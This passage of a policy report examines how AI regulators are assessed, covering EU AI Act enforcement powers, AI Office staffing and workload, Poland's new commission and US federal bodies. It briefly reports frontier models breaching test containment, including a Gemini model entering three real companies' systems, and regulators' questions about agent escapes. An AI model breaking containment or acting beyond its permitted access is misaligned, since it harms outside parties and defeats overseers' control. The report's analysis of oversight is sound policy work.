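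Existing research does little to show whether a frontier AI regulator's procedures predict its safety rules. Wang uses the term strategic selectivity to explain why governments expand their capacity. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) classifies dealings between states and AI companies by whose power grows or shrinks, not by whom a given agency hears. Neither work tests the link between procedures and rules. Corporate Europe Observatory refers to "structural advantages" but did not set out to test Jessop's theory, so describing the Code as a case of strategic selectivity is an interpretation of the group's findings.

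To test selectivity properly, a researcher would record, before drafting starts, who meets the drafters, how long each group has to reply and whose consent the regulator needs. The researcher would then predict which groups' requests will enter the text and check the prediction against all the written submissions. If groups with poor access prevail on disputed clauses as often as groups with good access, selectivity explains little. Dated drafts would also help, because a change the chairs settled on before meeting the companies cannot have resulted from the meeting.

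A change of procedure would provide stronger evidence. For instance, the AI Office might revise the Code in sessions open to all participants and share the minutes with all of them. If the providers still won as many concessions as before, their separate workshops were probably not what mattered in 2025, and their power to refuse to sign would be the next explanation to examine.

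## How to assess a regulator: lessons from comparing digital regulators

Testing either theory requires knowing what a regulator could do, and whom its officials had heard from, before it chose a measure. An adviser needs the same information to judge whether a measure is practical. The answers to four questions provide most of it.

| Question | Document that answers it | Misleading sign |
|---|---|---|
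| What may the body lawfully demand, inspect, order or forbid? | The articles of its statute that grant powers, with their definitions and starting dates | A large maximum fine |
| Who works there, with what skills and pay? | The staffing table in its budget and the pay scales in its job notices | The number of authorised posts |
| Which procedures already run? | Its case register and annual enforcement reports | A legal deadline for starting one |
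| Where does it sit, and whose consent does it need? | The rules on appointment, dismissal, budget and approval of decisions | The word "independent" in its statute |

Whether a regulator is ready depends on the policy measure and the date. A regulator may be able to receive incident reports but not to license models, and a new budget can change what it can do.

### Legal powers

A law can grant some of these powers and withhold others. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* notes that Japan's 2025 AI statute only lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose non-compliance. The statute sets no fines for companies.

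The assessor must also check what each power applies to. South Korea's AI Basic Act distinguishes "high-impact" AI, defined by its sector and consequences, from "high-performance" AI, defined partly by a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Different provisions apply to each, so a power over high-impact systems may not cover a frontier model.

In the EU, national authorities generally supervise high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, according to *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. A national authority might therefore be able to withdraw a recruitment tool but have no power over the general-purpose model it runs on. A regulator may also be weaker than its maximum fine suggests, because it must prove a breach before imposing a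 fine and may lack the power to obtain the evidence.

### Staff

Article 70 of the AI Act provides a useful checklist. *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act* (Parisini and Dervishaj, 2025) explains that national authorities must have enough permanently available staff with expertise in AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. Governments must review these skills every year and report to the Commission every two years on the authorities' money and staff.

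A regulator's headcount is a poor guide to its skills. A regulator with three hundred lawyers may have nobody who can test an AI model, and authorised posts may stay empty for years. Pay matters because private employers usually offer AI and cybersecurity specialists more.

A regulator's size still matters to some extent. Bruegel cites a 2018 study by Koop and Hanretty of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, which found that larger authorities tended to do better work. However, the study measured quality by reputation, and size may not explain the result, because governments that care about competition may both fund their authorities well and support them in other ways.

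### Procedures

An existing procedure can save a regulator years. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that banking supervisors have tested and overseen machine-learning models since at least the 2008 financial crisis. A new agency would have to write its own methods and train people to use them.

An agency may not have started a procedure that the law requires it to start. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examined how US agencies had carried out two executive orders and one statute on AI from 2019 and 2020. This Stanford study, now mainly of historical interest, broke the three texts into 45 requirements, searched for public evidence that agencies had met each one, and could verify fewer than 40% of them. It also checked up to 220 agencies for the inventories of AI uses that one of the orders required.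 Nearly half had not published one, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

Agencies may have met some requirements without leaving public evidence, so the first figure could understate what they did. The figure for inventories is stronger evidence, because agencies were required to publish them. It shows that agencies can fail to carry out a presidential order even when they only have to publish a list. The requirements mostly concerned the government's own use of AI rather than the regulation of companies, and the figures do not describe agencies today.

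### Position

Position covers who appoints and dismisses the head of the body, who controls its money and who must approve its decisions. Bruegel's review of earlier research suggests that independence usually helps or makes no measurable difference. Ma (2010) found that real independence improved the enforcement of competition law, but that formal independence had no such effect when governments kept political control of the agency. Guidi (2015) confirmed this. The assessor should therefore check whether ministers have cut the budget after an unwelcome decision or removed a head before the end of a term.

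Bruegel uses a game to show how position can affect enforcement even when legal powers stay the same. The EU decides whether to enforce its digital rules against US companies, and the United States decides whether to impose a tariff. Enforcement brings the EU a benefit *B* and costs the United States *L*. A trade war costs the EU *D*<sub>EU</sub> and the United States *D*<sub>US</sub>, and *D*<sub>EU</sub> is larger than *B*. Each cell gives the EU's result first.

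| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | *B* − *D*<sub>EU</sub>, −*L* − *D*<sub>US</sub> | *B*, −*L* |
| EU does not enforce | −*D*<sub>EU</sub>, −*D*<sub>US</sub> | 0, 0 |

The EU gains *B* by enforcing, and the United States saves *D*<sub>US</sub> by not imposing a tariff, regardless of what the other does. The expected result is therefore enforcement without a tariff.

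That changes if the United States credibly commits to retaliating whenever the EU enforces. Enforcing then gives the EU *B* − *D*<sub>EU</sub>, which is less than the zero it gets by not enforcing, so it gives way. If an independent agency makes the decision instead of politicians, the threat can no longer stop enforcement. The United States would only hurt itself by carrying out the threat, so Bruegel expects retaliation to become untenable.

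This last step assumes that the United States will drop a commitment that the previous step treated as firm. If the United States does not, the agency keeps enforcing and the EU ends up worse off than if it had given way. Politicians under pressure could also change the law the agency enforces.

### Why a single total misleads

A regulator usually needs a good enough answer to all four questions, because a strong answer to one does not make up for a weak answer to another. Without a right of entry, a regulator's experts may never see a model's safeguards, however many experts it hires. Inspectors who can enter but have no technical knowledge cannot judge what they see. The exception is when the regulator can borrow what it lacks, for example by hiring an outside laboratory.

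An average conceals this limit because it lets strengths offset weaknesses. The August 2026 evaluation framework groups 25 criteria into five categories and scores the parts of each criterion from 1, for an absent provision, to 5, for a fully specified one. Each category counts for a fifth of the total. Institutional capacity is one of six criteria in its category, and "resources and expertise" is one of its four parts. The weight of that part is

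1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/120.

A country that scores 1 instead of 5 on it therefore loses 4/120 of a point, or about 0.03, from its total out of 5. If the country also scored 1 on everything under a separate criterion for resource requirements, it would lose another 0.13. With full marks elsewhere, its total would be 4.83, even though its policies made no provision for the regulator's money, staff or equipment.

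The framework warns against relying on the total and requires separate results for each category and criterion. But the category score also hides much of the problem, since a 1 on resources and expertise lowers it by only a sixth of a point. The framework also acknowledges that the steps between scores may not be equal, which makes averaging the scores questionable.

Several of the framework's indicators are still good prompts for an assessor. Those on legal force, compliance monitoring and penalties help in assessing a regulator's powers, those on expertise, funding and human resources its staff, and those on independence and coordination its position. The framework also marks an item "not scorable" when evidence is missing, so that an assessor doesn't treat an unpublished budget as proof that the regulator has no budget.

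The framework is meant for comparing national policies, and its weaknesses matter more when judging a particular regulator. One indicator combines independence with legal authority, although a ministry can have strong powers and no independence. This breaks the framework's rule of separating features that can differ in practice. The top score for resources requires guaranteed funding and a recruitment plan, so a body could earn it before hiring anyone. No indicator directly records which procedures a body has already used. The framework also favours a dedicated AI body over existing regulators that share the work, without evidence that the dedicated body performs better. It has not yet been applied to complete national portfolios by several independent evaluators, so nobody knows how closely their scores would agree.

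### Data protection and online platforms

The EU enforces its rules for large technology companies in two main ways. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its privacy law, relies on national authorities. In cross-border cases, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads, and a European board coordinates. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, puts the European Commission in charge of services with more than 45 million users in the EU and leaves smaller ones mainly to national authorities.

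The national data-protection authorities are stronger on powers and position than on staffing. Karaboga finds in *Data law institutions* that they have autonomy over their decisions, organisation and finances, and can issue binding orders and substantial fines. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed officials from authorities in all 27 member states for *GDPR in practice* (2024), and many described shortages of people and money.

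Central enforcement lets one team of specialists cover the whole EU market, but it also means the Commission's other aims, including trade, can influence enforcement. As of March 2026, Bruegel had found no evidence that the Commission had enforced the DSA wrongly, but it noted that a failure to open a case is hard to detect.

Digital regulators also differ in how they are funded. National data-protection authorities generally depend on public budgets, so a finance ministry can limit their work without changing their legal independence. Under the DSA, the Commission charges large platforms an annual fee based on their number of EU users, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The fee makes supervision less dependent on the public budget, though the Commission remains a political body. The AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to pay such a fee.

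Bruegel offers a rough guide to how many staff central supervision needs. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority expects to have slightly more than 400 staff, half of whom would supervise directly, for 40 financial groups, or about ten per group. Bruegel applied a similar ratio to the 21 platforms and search engines then under central supervision and estimated that a separate DSA agency would need 200 to 250 people. Bruegel calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and a bank may take more or less work to supervise than a platform or an AI developer.

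Central enforcement under the DSA has not been especially fast. The law's rules for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission issued its first infringement decision, against X, in December 2025. Because the DSA and the GDPR regulate different conduct, comparing them cannot establish which enforcement design works better. The main reasons to enforce frontier AI rules centrally are that there are few developers and they operate across borders. Otherwise, each of the 27 EU countries would need to find specialists to examine the same few models.

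### National authorities under the AI Act

The AI Act lets each country choose its own regulators for AI systems, though not for general-purpose models. Parisini and Dervishaj compared the plans of eight member states up to April 2025, along with the body that supervises the EU's own institutions. They recorded whether each country concentrated the work or spread it out, whether it used existing bodies, and whether it divided oversight by economic sector.

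Most often, countries divided AI supervision among several authorities. Finland proposed many existing authorities, including those for transport, medicines, energy and finance, and Luxembourg named eight. Only Hungary and Poland planned new AI bodies, while the other six countries used existing ones. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency as the main supervisor, and Cyprus chose its communications commissioner.

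These choices fit the prediction that legislatures will give new work to existing bodies even when they could create new ones. They do not prove that governments were following habit, because countries had to name their authorities by August 2025 and using existing ones was quicker.

The study is also a limited guide to regulatory capacity. Its eight early movers may not represent other countries, and official documents could not show how agencies that had barely begun would work. Its categories are sometimes hard to apply. The study calls Italy centralised and Lithuania fragmented, although each divided the work between two agencies. Both of Italy's agencies are under government control, while one of Lithuania's is independent, so the label partly reflects government control. The study lists Spain among the countries that had not acted, although *A Look Ahead at EU Digital Regulation* (Jaursch,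 2024) had reported that Spain was setting up a completely new AI regulator.

Jaursch doubted that countries could combine all their digital regulators into one, because each field already had its own authorities. When Germany chose its main DSA regulator, federal and state agencies defended their existing responsibilities and slowed the decision. European rules can still change existing regulators. To provide the "complete independence" that the GDPR and the DSA require, Germany made its federal data-protection authority a supreme federal authority and created an independent unit inside its network regulator.

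As a compromise, Novelli and colleagues suggest that Germany create an AI "competence centre" within an existing authority, such as the banking supervisor, where lawyers and computer scientists would work together on particular cases. They prefer this to a new agency, which would take longer to establish and might lack knowledge of individual industries. However, they expect the technical posts to be hard to fill.

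Most EU countries missed the deadline to designate their AI Act authorities. By early 2026, only nine of the 27 had officially done so, and ten more were in the process, according to *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026).

### Poland's new commission

Poland was among the late countries. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rząd wreszcie przyjął projekt ustawy wdrażającej AI Act*, its supervisor should have been operating by 2 August 2025. The president signed the law creating it almost a year later, on 24 July 2026. The new body is called KRiBSI, from the Polish initials of "Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence" (Króliński's translation).

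KRiBSI has strong formal powers. It can inspect companies, fine them and withdraw unlawful AI systems from the market, according to TVN24's *Rząd szykuje kontrolę nad AI w Polsce. Komisja przyjęła projekt ustawy*. Under the government's bill, it could also order an app that directly threatened people's health off the market without waiting for a court. These powers cover AI systems but not frontier models.

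The government's main argument for a single body was staffing. In its impact assessment, it warned that AI specialists were scarce and that separate regulators would compete for them. The commission has seats for the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators, which should supply some knowledge of their industries. An advisory council of 9 to 15 experts may also help, but its members are unpaid and its opinions do not bind the commission, so it cannot replace inspectors.

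KRiBSI began without procedures. Spider's Web's *Polska powołuje "policję od AI". Nadchodzą kontrole i gigantyczne kary* (2026) reports that the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, also had to amend its own rules before it could elect the chair. The law required the chair to be appointed by 11 October and KRiBSI to hold its first meeting by November. Some of the rules on inspections and enforcement were due to apply from 28 October, before the deadline for that meeting.

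The commission's position is mixed. The 2024 draft let the prime minister appoint the chair, but under the final law, the Sejm elects the chair with the Senate's consent, according to Spider's Web. That makes the chair less dependent on the government.

KRiBSI's support unit became more dependent on the government as the bill was revised. Earlier drafts had given KRiBSI a separate bureau, but the Ministry of Finance objected to the cost. The February 2026 draft put the support unit, which does the daily enforcement work, inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs. As Króliński points out, the ministry would then run the staff, budget and infrastructure of a body that is supposed to oversee its policy area independently. He wrote before the bill reached parliament, so an assessor should confirm the arrangement in the enacted law and the ministry's budget.

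A minister could weaken such a commission by leaving posts empty, without giving it an order. But the arrangement might work well if the ministry fills posts quickly and doesn't interfere in cases. Vacancy figures and the commission's first decisions would be better evidence than the chair's guarantees.

### Whether the EU needs an independent agency

Bruegel recommended that the Commission hand its DSA enforcement powers to an independent EU agency, but did not yet recommend this for the AI Act. Its reasons mostly concern timing and political pressure.

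The DSA faces more political pressure than the AI Act because it touches on free speech. Its obligations are also fairly settled, so separating its enforcers from the officials who draft new rules would do little harm. The AI Act is less stable. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them only after ChatGPT was released. In November 2025 the Commission proposed further amendments before the Act had fully taken effect. Moving enforcement to a separate agency would take expertise away from the officials who still have to revise the law.

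The legal obstacle is smaller for AI. The Meroni doctrine, from a 1958 court judgment, bars the Commission from giving outside bodies broad discretion over policy. The court has since relaxed this limit for technical work under clear criteria. Bruegel considers much of the AI Act to be technical product regulation, which an agency could enforce with little discretion.

Bruegel reached its conclusion about the AI Act before the Commission's first enforcement steps in August 2026. If AI companies or foreign governments begin to press the Commission over individual cases, the argument for an independent agency will become stronger, even if the rules are still changing. But the AI Act doesn't require a review of whether the EU needs such an agency until 2029. Bruegel estimates that a DSA agency would take three to four years to establish. If an AI agency took as long, one created after the review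 would open in 2032 at the earliest.

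## The European Union: strong powers and a small staff

The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and will continue to do so unless the 2029 review leads to a separate agency. The law lets it demand documents, test models, have them withdrawn and fine their developers. Between August and late November 2026, it is publicly known to have used only its power to demand information.

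### A new chapter in a product-safety law

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act followed a template that the EU adopted in 2008 for products such as toys, lifts and machinery. A manufacturer checks its product against the legal requirements, writes technical documentation showing that it meets them, and attaches the CE mark. If the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, the law presumes that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. For some riskier products, an outside body checks the manufacturer's work. National authorities monitor the market and can have dangerous products withdrawn.

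This template works best for products with a known purpose. The 2021 proposal therefore based its strictest duties on how a system is used, such as for screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single use, and the proposal had no rules for developers of such models.

Member states had begun to discuss this gap before ChatGPT appeared. Their common position of 6 December 2022, adopted six days after its release, would have extended the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems and let the Commission adapt the details later. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models", including risk reduction, documentation and registration in an EU database. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise of December 2023 created a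 separate chapter that requires documentation from nearly all developers of general-purpose models. It adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

This is layering, and it fits Mahoney and Thelen's conditions fairly well. The draft's requirements were already detailed, and the governments and companies that had spent two years negotiating them were reluctant to start again.

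Much of the new chapter is modelled on the older law. Model developers must keep technical documentation, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Developers can eventually show that they comply by following harmonised standards. The Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled, much as a national authority can with a toy.

The Act's disputed exemption for research and testing also follows the model of product-safety law, where duties generally start when a product goes on the market. That makes sense for a toy, which can hurt few people before it is sold, but a frontier model can attack outside computers during a test. The problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

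The template does not explain every gap. It already included outside checks before sale, but legislators did not extend them to general-purpose models, so a developer can release one without anyone's approval. One reason may be that no accredited body knew how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Opposition from three large governments is at least as plausible.

National authorities enforce most product-safety rules, but only the Commission can enforce the chapter on models. The procedure came from outside product-safety law and lets the Commission request information, accept binding commitments and impose fines, much as it does in competition cases and under the Digital Services Act. Its officials had decades of practice in questioning and fining companies, but almost none in finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

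### The powers, article by article

Four articles of the Act contain the main enforcement powers.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.

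Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the board of member states. It can do so to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts for the evaluation. An evaluation can follow a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

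Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require risk reduction only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For withdrawal, the text requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, but the Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal in court without test results. If a developer offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

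Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's substantive rules, ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model and failing to carry out a corrective measure. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 turnover would have been slightly less than €400 million, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*.

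The articles depend on one another in practice. Someone has to write the questions in an information request and read the answers, and an evaluation requires people who can run the tests. An order to reduce a systemic risk depends on that evaluation, so a shortage of technical staff limits the use of Article 93 without changing its legal force.

The Commission can also inspect premises and interview people, but Mondaq lists this power only for the AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. Articles 91 to 93 give no such power over the model itself, so officials can demand access to a model but cannot use these articles to inspect a laboratory and see how its staff contain the model during testing.

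The AI Office has opened some channels for getting information without the developer's cooperation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on another developer's model. A complaint from such a company can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry. Neither channel guarantees that officials will hear of a particular incident, but an employee may know things that the company left out of its report.

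### How a voluntary code becomes evidence

The Act states its safety duties in general terms. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. It does not specify how many tests are enough. Under the product-safety template, a harmonised standard would supply this detail. Until one exists, developers can rely on the Code of Practice, and large providers had privileged access to its drafting.

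The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A developer that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the Act on the points the standard covers. The Code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies, but does not create that presumption. The Commission can still demand information from a signatory, test its model and conclude that the signatory has broken the Act.

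Signing the Code mainly changes what the developer has to prove. The AI Office can ask a signatory whether it is following the Code. A developer that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate, and officials have to judge those methods from scratch. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) also lists Amazon as a signatory. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security.

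In practice, the Code has some influence over companies that refuse to sign it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, interprets the first information requests to mean that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, officials will use the Code to assess non-signatories' safety work too.

The Code is more specific than the Act about who should test models. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation without specifying who must do it, so a developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that competent internal testing satisfies the law. The Code asks signatories for independent external evaluation, with some exceptions. According to ECO, Commissioner Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, which describes the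 Code better than Article 55.

The Code saves work for a small regulator because developers write the documents, and officials can compare them easily when they follow a common pattern. But a developer can write a good report about a dangerous model, and only someone who tests the model independently is likely to discover the danger.

### How many people enforce the rules

Published staff figures range from about 35 to about 145 because they count different groups. The most detailed breakdown comes from a Commission official whom Soares quotes. In July 2026 the whole Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in the AI safety team (unit A3) and 34 in the regulation and compliance team.

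Other figures for the enforcement staff are close to the size of one of these teams. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) refers to the evaluation unit. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, told Soares that "only about 35 people" worked on enforcement. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Departures or a different way of counting temporary staff could explain the gap between "over 40" and 38.

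The larger disagreement is over which staff count as enforcers. A case needs lawyers as well as engineers, so it is reasonable to count the safety and compliance teams together, which gives 72 people. That is an upper limit for the two teams, because the compliance team also works on the Act's other rules. The remaining 73 people work in the Office's four other teams and shouldn't count as model inspectors.

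The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports that recruitment is slow, largely because the EU's rigid pay scales compete poorly with private AI salaries. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office's new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, and the same pay scales would apply to them.

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase the enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a brief report on a Czech business site. Soares describes what may be the same letter, addressed to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen, but does not mention the figure of 160. Dagens PS gives a similar estimate of over 150. Neither AI Founders nor Dagens PS explains the basis for its number.

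The Office can also draw on outside expertise. Professor Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who studies how to verify and control AI systems, became its Lead Scientific Adviser in the summer of 2026. The 60 panel members contribute specialist knowledge, but they do so in a personal capacity and are not full-time investigators. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tests the most important models itself, according to ZDFheute. It waited months for access because the United States briefly stopped exports, and an EU official conceded to the news agency AFP that this could happen again. The EU's legal right to test an American model is of limited use while the US government forbids the company to provide it.

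### A workload calculation

A rough calculation shows which kinds of review the safety unit could carry out. It rests on five assumptions.

- Ten developers need close supervision. This is about the number that received safety questions from the Commission, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.
- Each developer releases three models or major updates a year that call for a review, which makes 30 reviews.
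- The unit has 38 staff, who spend half their time on these reviews. The other half goes on incidents, guidance, meetings and management.
- Each person works 44 weeks a year.
- A review takes 12 person-weeks. For example, three people might spend four weeks reading the developer's safety report and asking questions about it.

The time available is

38 × ½ × 44 = 836 person-weeks a year.

The time needed is

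30 × 12 = 360 person-weeks a year.

On these assumptions, the unit could read a report on every model and still have more than half its review time left. But reading a report is the least demanding kind of review. In the table, only the time per review changes.

| Person-weeks per review | Person-weeks for 30 reviews | Share of available time | Unit staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 360 | 43% | 16 |
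| 28 | 840 | 100% | 38 |
| 60 | 1,800 | 215% | 82 |
| 120 | 3,600 | 431% | 164 |

The unit can spend at most about 28 person-weeks on each review if it covers all 30 models. If six people needed ten weeks to test a model themselves, the unit could examine about 14. Even if all 38 proposed posts went to the safety unit, it could examine only about 28. A staff of 160 would allow about 117 person-weeks per model, enough for a team of ten to spend nearly three months on each.

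The least certain inputs are the number of releases and the time each review takes. The Act does not require the Office to evaluate every model, and outside experts could do some of the work. But a serious incident could occupy many of the same specialists for weeks, and several developers might release models in the same month. The calculation also leaves out the lawyers who would turn a worrying test result into a legal case.

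Bruegel's ratio, taken from the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, is about ten staff per supervised group. At that ratio, the Office would need about 100 people to supervise ten developers, but its safety and compliance teams have at most 72. By this rough measure, the Office is short of staff, but not hopelessly so.

Soares reports that Touzet wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Her view fits the figures, since a small unit can test some models thoroughly or read about all of them, but cannot test them all. The drawback is that a smaller developer may have weaker safeguards, and the Office would probably learn of the weakness later.

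### The first requests

Mätzler dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely because he works with the companies concerned and 29 August was a Saturday.

One set of questions, on safety, covered how developers protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), Virkkunen later said the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The other set, on copyright, went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

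TVN24 quotes Virkkunen as saying that about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone. ZDFheute reports more than 30 requests in total, which fits Virkkunen's figures and suggests that Mondaq may have mistaken the total for the copyright figure.

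According to Mätzler, the August documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes the same rule for the AI systems that the Office supervises. For models, however, it interprets Article 101 as allowing a fine for ignoring a request, so a reply may not be optional despite the title.

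All the companies that received the safety questions had replied by 9 November, and officials were studying the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. In further questions dated 6 November, the Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic which models had caused the incidents and how the companies had changed their practices. The Scientific Panel contributed questions, and the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

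The answers to these questions may be incomplete. ECO reports that Virkkunen suspected companies are sometimes unaware of what their own AI agents are doing. Officials can fine a company for withholding what it knows, but that won't recover information the company never recorded. They would need access to the company's logs or the right to examine its test environment, and how much of this they can demand depends partly on the dispute about the research exemption.

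The Euronews article *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating the two companies. But Virkkunen said in November that it was also possible to open investigations, which suggests that no formal one had begun. The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions information requests and early planning on evaluations, but no evaluation under Article 92, no corrective measure under Article 93 and no fine.

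This sequence fits historical institutionalism, which predicts that a regulator will begin with a procedure it already runs. But it is a weak test of the theory, because most enforcers ask questions before they impose penalties, and Article 92 lists insufficient information from requests as one ground for an evaluation.

The theory's more informative prediction is that a body without enough experts of its own will hand demanding work back to the companies, and the AI Office has partly done so. TVN24 reports that the Office sent guidance on how external evaluations should work along with its questions. Virkkunen explained that models have become harder to assess and that good evaluation takes talent, expertise and time. The companies must find and pay the evaluators, while the Office checks the work. However, ENISA's tests show that the EU can do some technical work itself, at least in cybersecurity.

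### Dialogue or early penalties

The Commission prefers to talk to providers before using its formal powers. An official told Soares that the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with them while it monitored the market. The Act allows the Office to hold a structured dialogue before it demands information, access or corrective measures. This also suits a small staff, because a company that willingly explains its methods saves officials months of work, and one that fixes a problem may spare them a court case.

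Technical uncertainty is also an argument for patience. Nobody has settled how to measure some of the risks, and a fine based on a poor test might not survive an appeal. If the Commission lost its first case, other developers would have more reason to resist. Officials can also use early questions to learn what good practice looks like across several companies before they accuse one of falling short.

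Critics reply that dialogue works only if companies expect penalties when it fails. In a letter, researchers and civil-society groups urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained of Europe's "silence" after the July incident, but the powers had not yet taken effect. The Office sent its first questions about a month later.

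Pressure from the United States may also explain the Commission's caution. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". According to ZDFheute, an EU official told AFP that dependence on the United States affects enforcement of the AI rules. This supports Bruegel's concern that a political body may give way to a threat that an independent agency could ignore. If Bruegel is right, hiring more inspectors will not by itself lead to more fines.

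Critics also disagree about priorities. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, warned the Commission against spending all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, according to Dagens PS. She wanted enforcement to cover the full range of risks, not only those in the news. Touzet would start with a few advanced developers, possibly with cyber risk as the first subject, but she also warned against neglecting biological risks just because no visible incident has occurred. With fewer than 40 people in its safety unit, the Office would find it hard to satisfy both critics.

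The two sides are closer on cases that need little technical judgement. Officials do not have to test a model to establish that its developer has failed to publish a training-data summary, and they can fine a company that ignores their questions without proving that its model is dangerous. The Office's existing staff could handle early penalties of this kind. The penalties would show that deadlines matter, but would do little to reduce the risk that a model escapes during a test. To reduce that risk, the Office would need to examine how developers contain their models, and would probably need a court ruling on how far the research exemption extends.

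## The United States: borrowed federal powers and new state laws

The US federal government has nearly the opposite problem from the AI Office, which has a law written for frontier models but too few staff to apply all of it. The federal government employs many people who measure technology, control exports or investigate companies, but no federal statute makes any of them responsible for keeping frontier models safe. When officials wanted to take a model off the market in June 2026, they used an export law.

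### Three federal bodies

Two of the three federal bodies that matter most are in the Commerce Department. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement laboratory whose AI standards are voluntary. The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The other is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The third body, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is a separate agency that enforces consumer-protection and competition law.

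| Body | Powers over a developer | Size in fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None; it tests models that developers agree to share | $10 million, a few dozen staff |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Can require a licence before an export and penalise violations | About $190 million, some 500 staff |
| FTC | Can demand documents and testimony, and sue over deceptive or unfair conduct | About $425 million, some 1,300 staff |

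Congress has since changed these budgets, so the figures give only a sense of scale. They show that little of the money went to the one body whose main work is testing advanced models.

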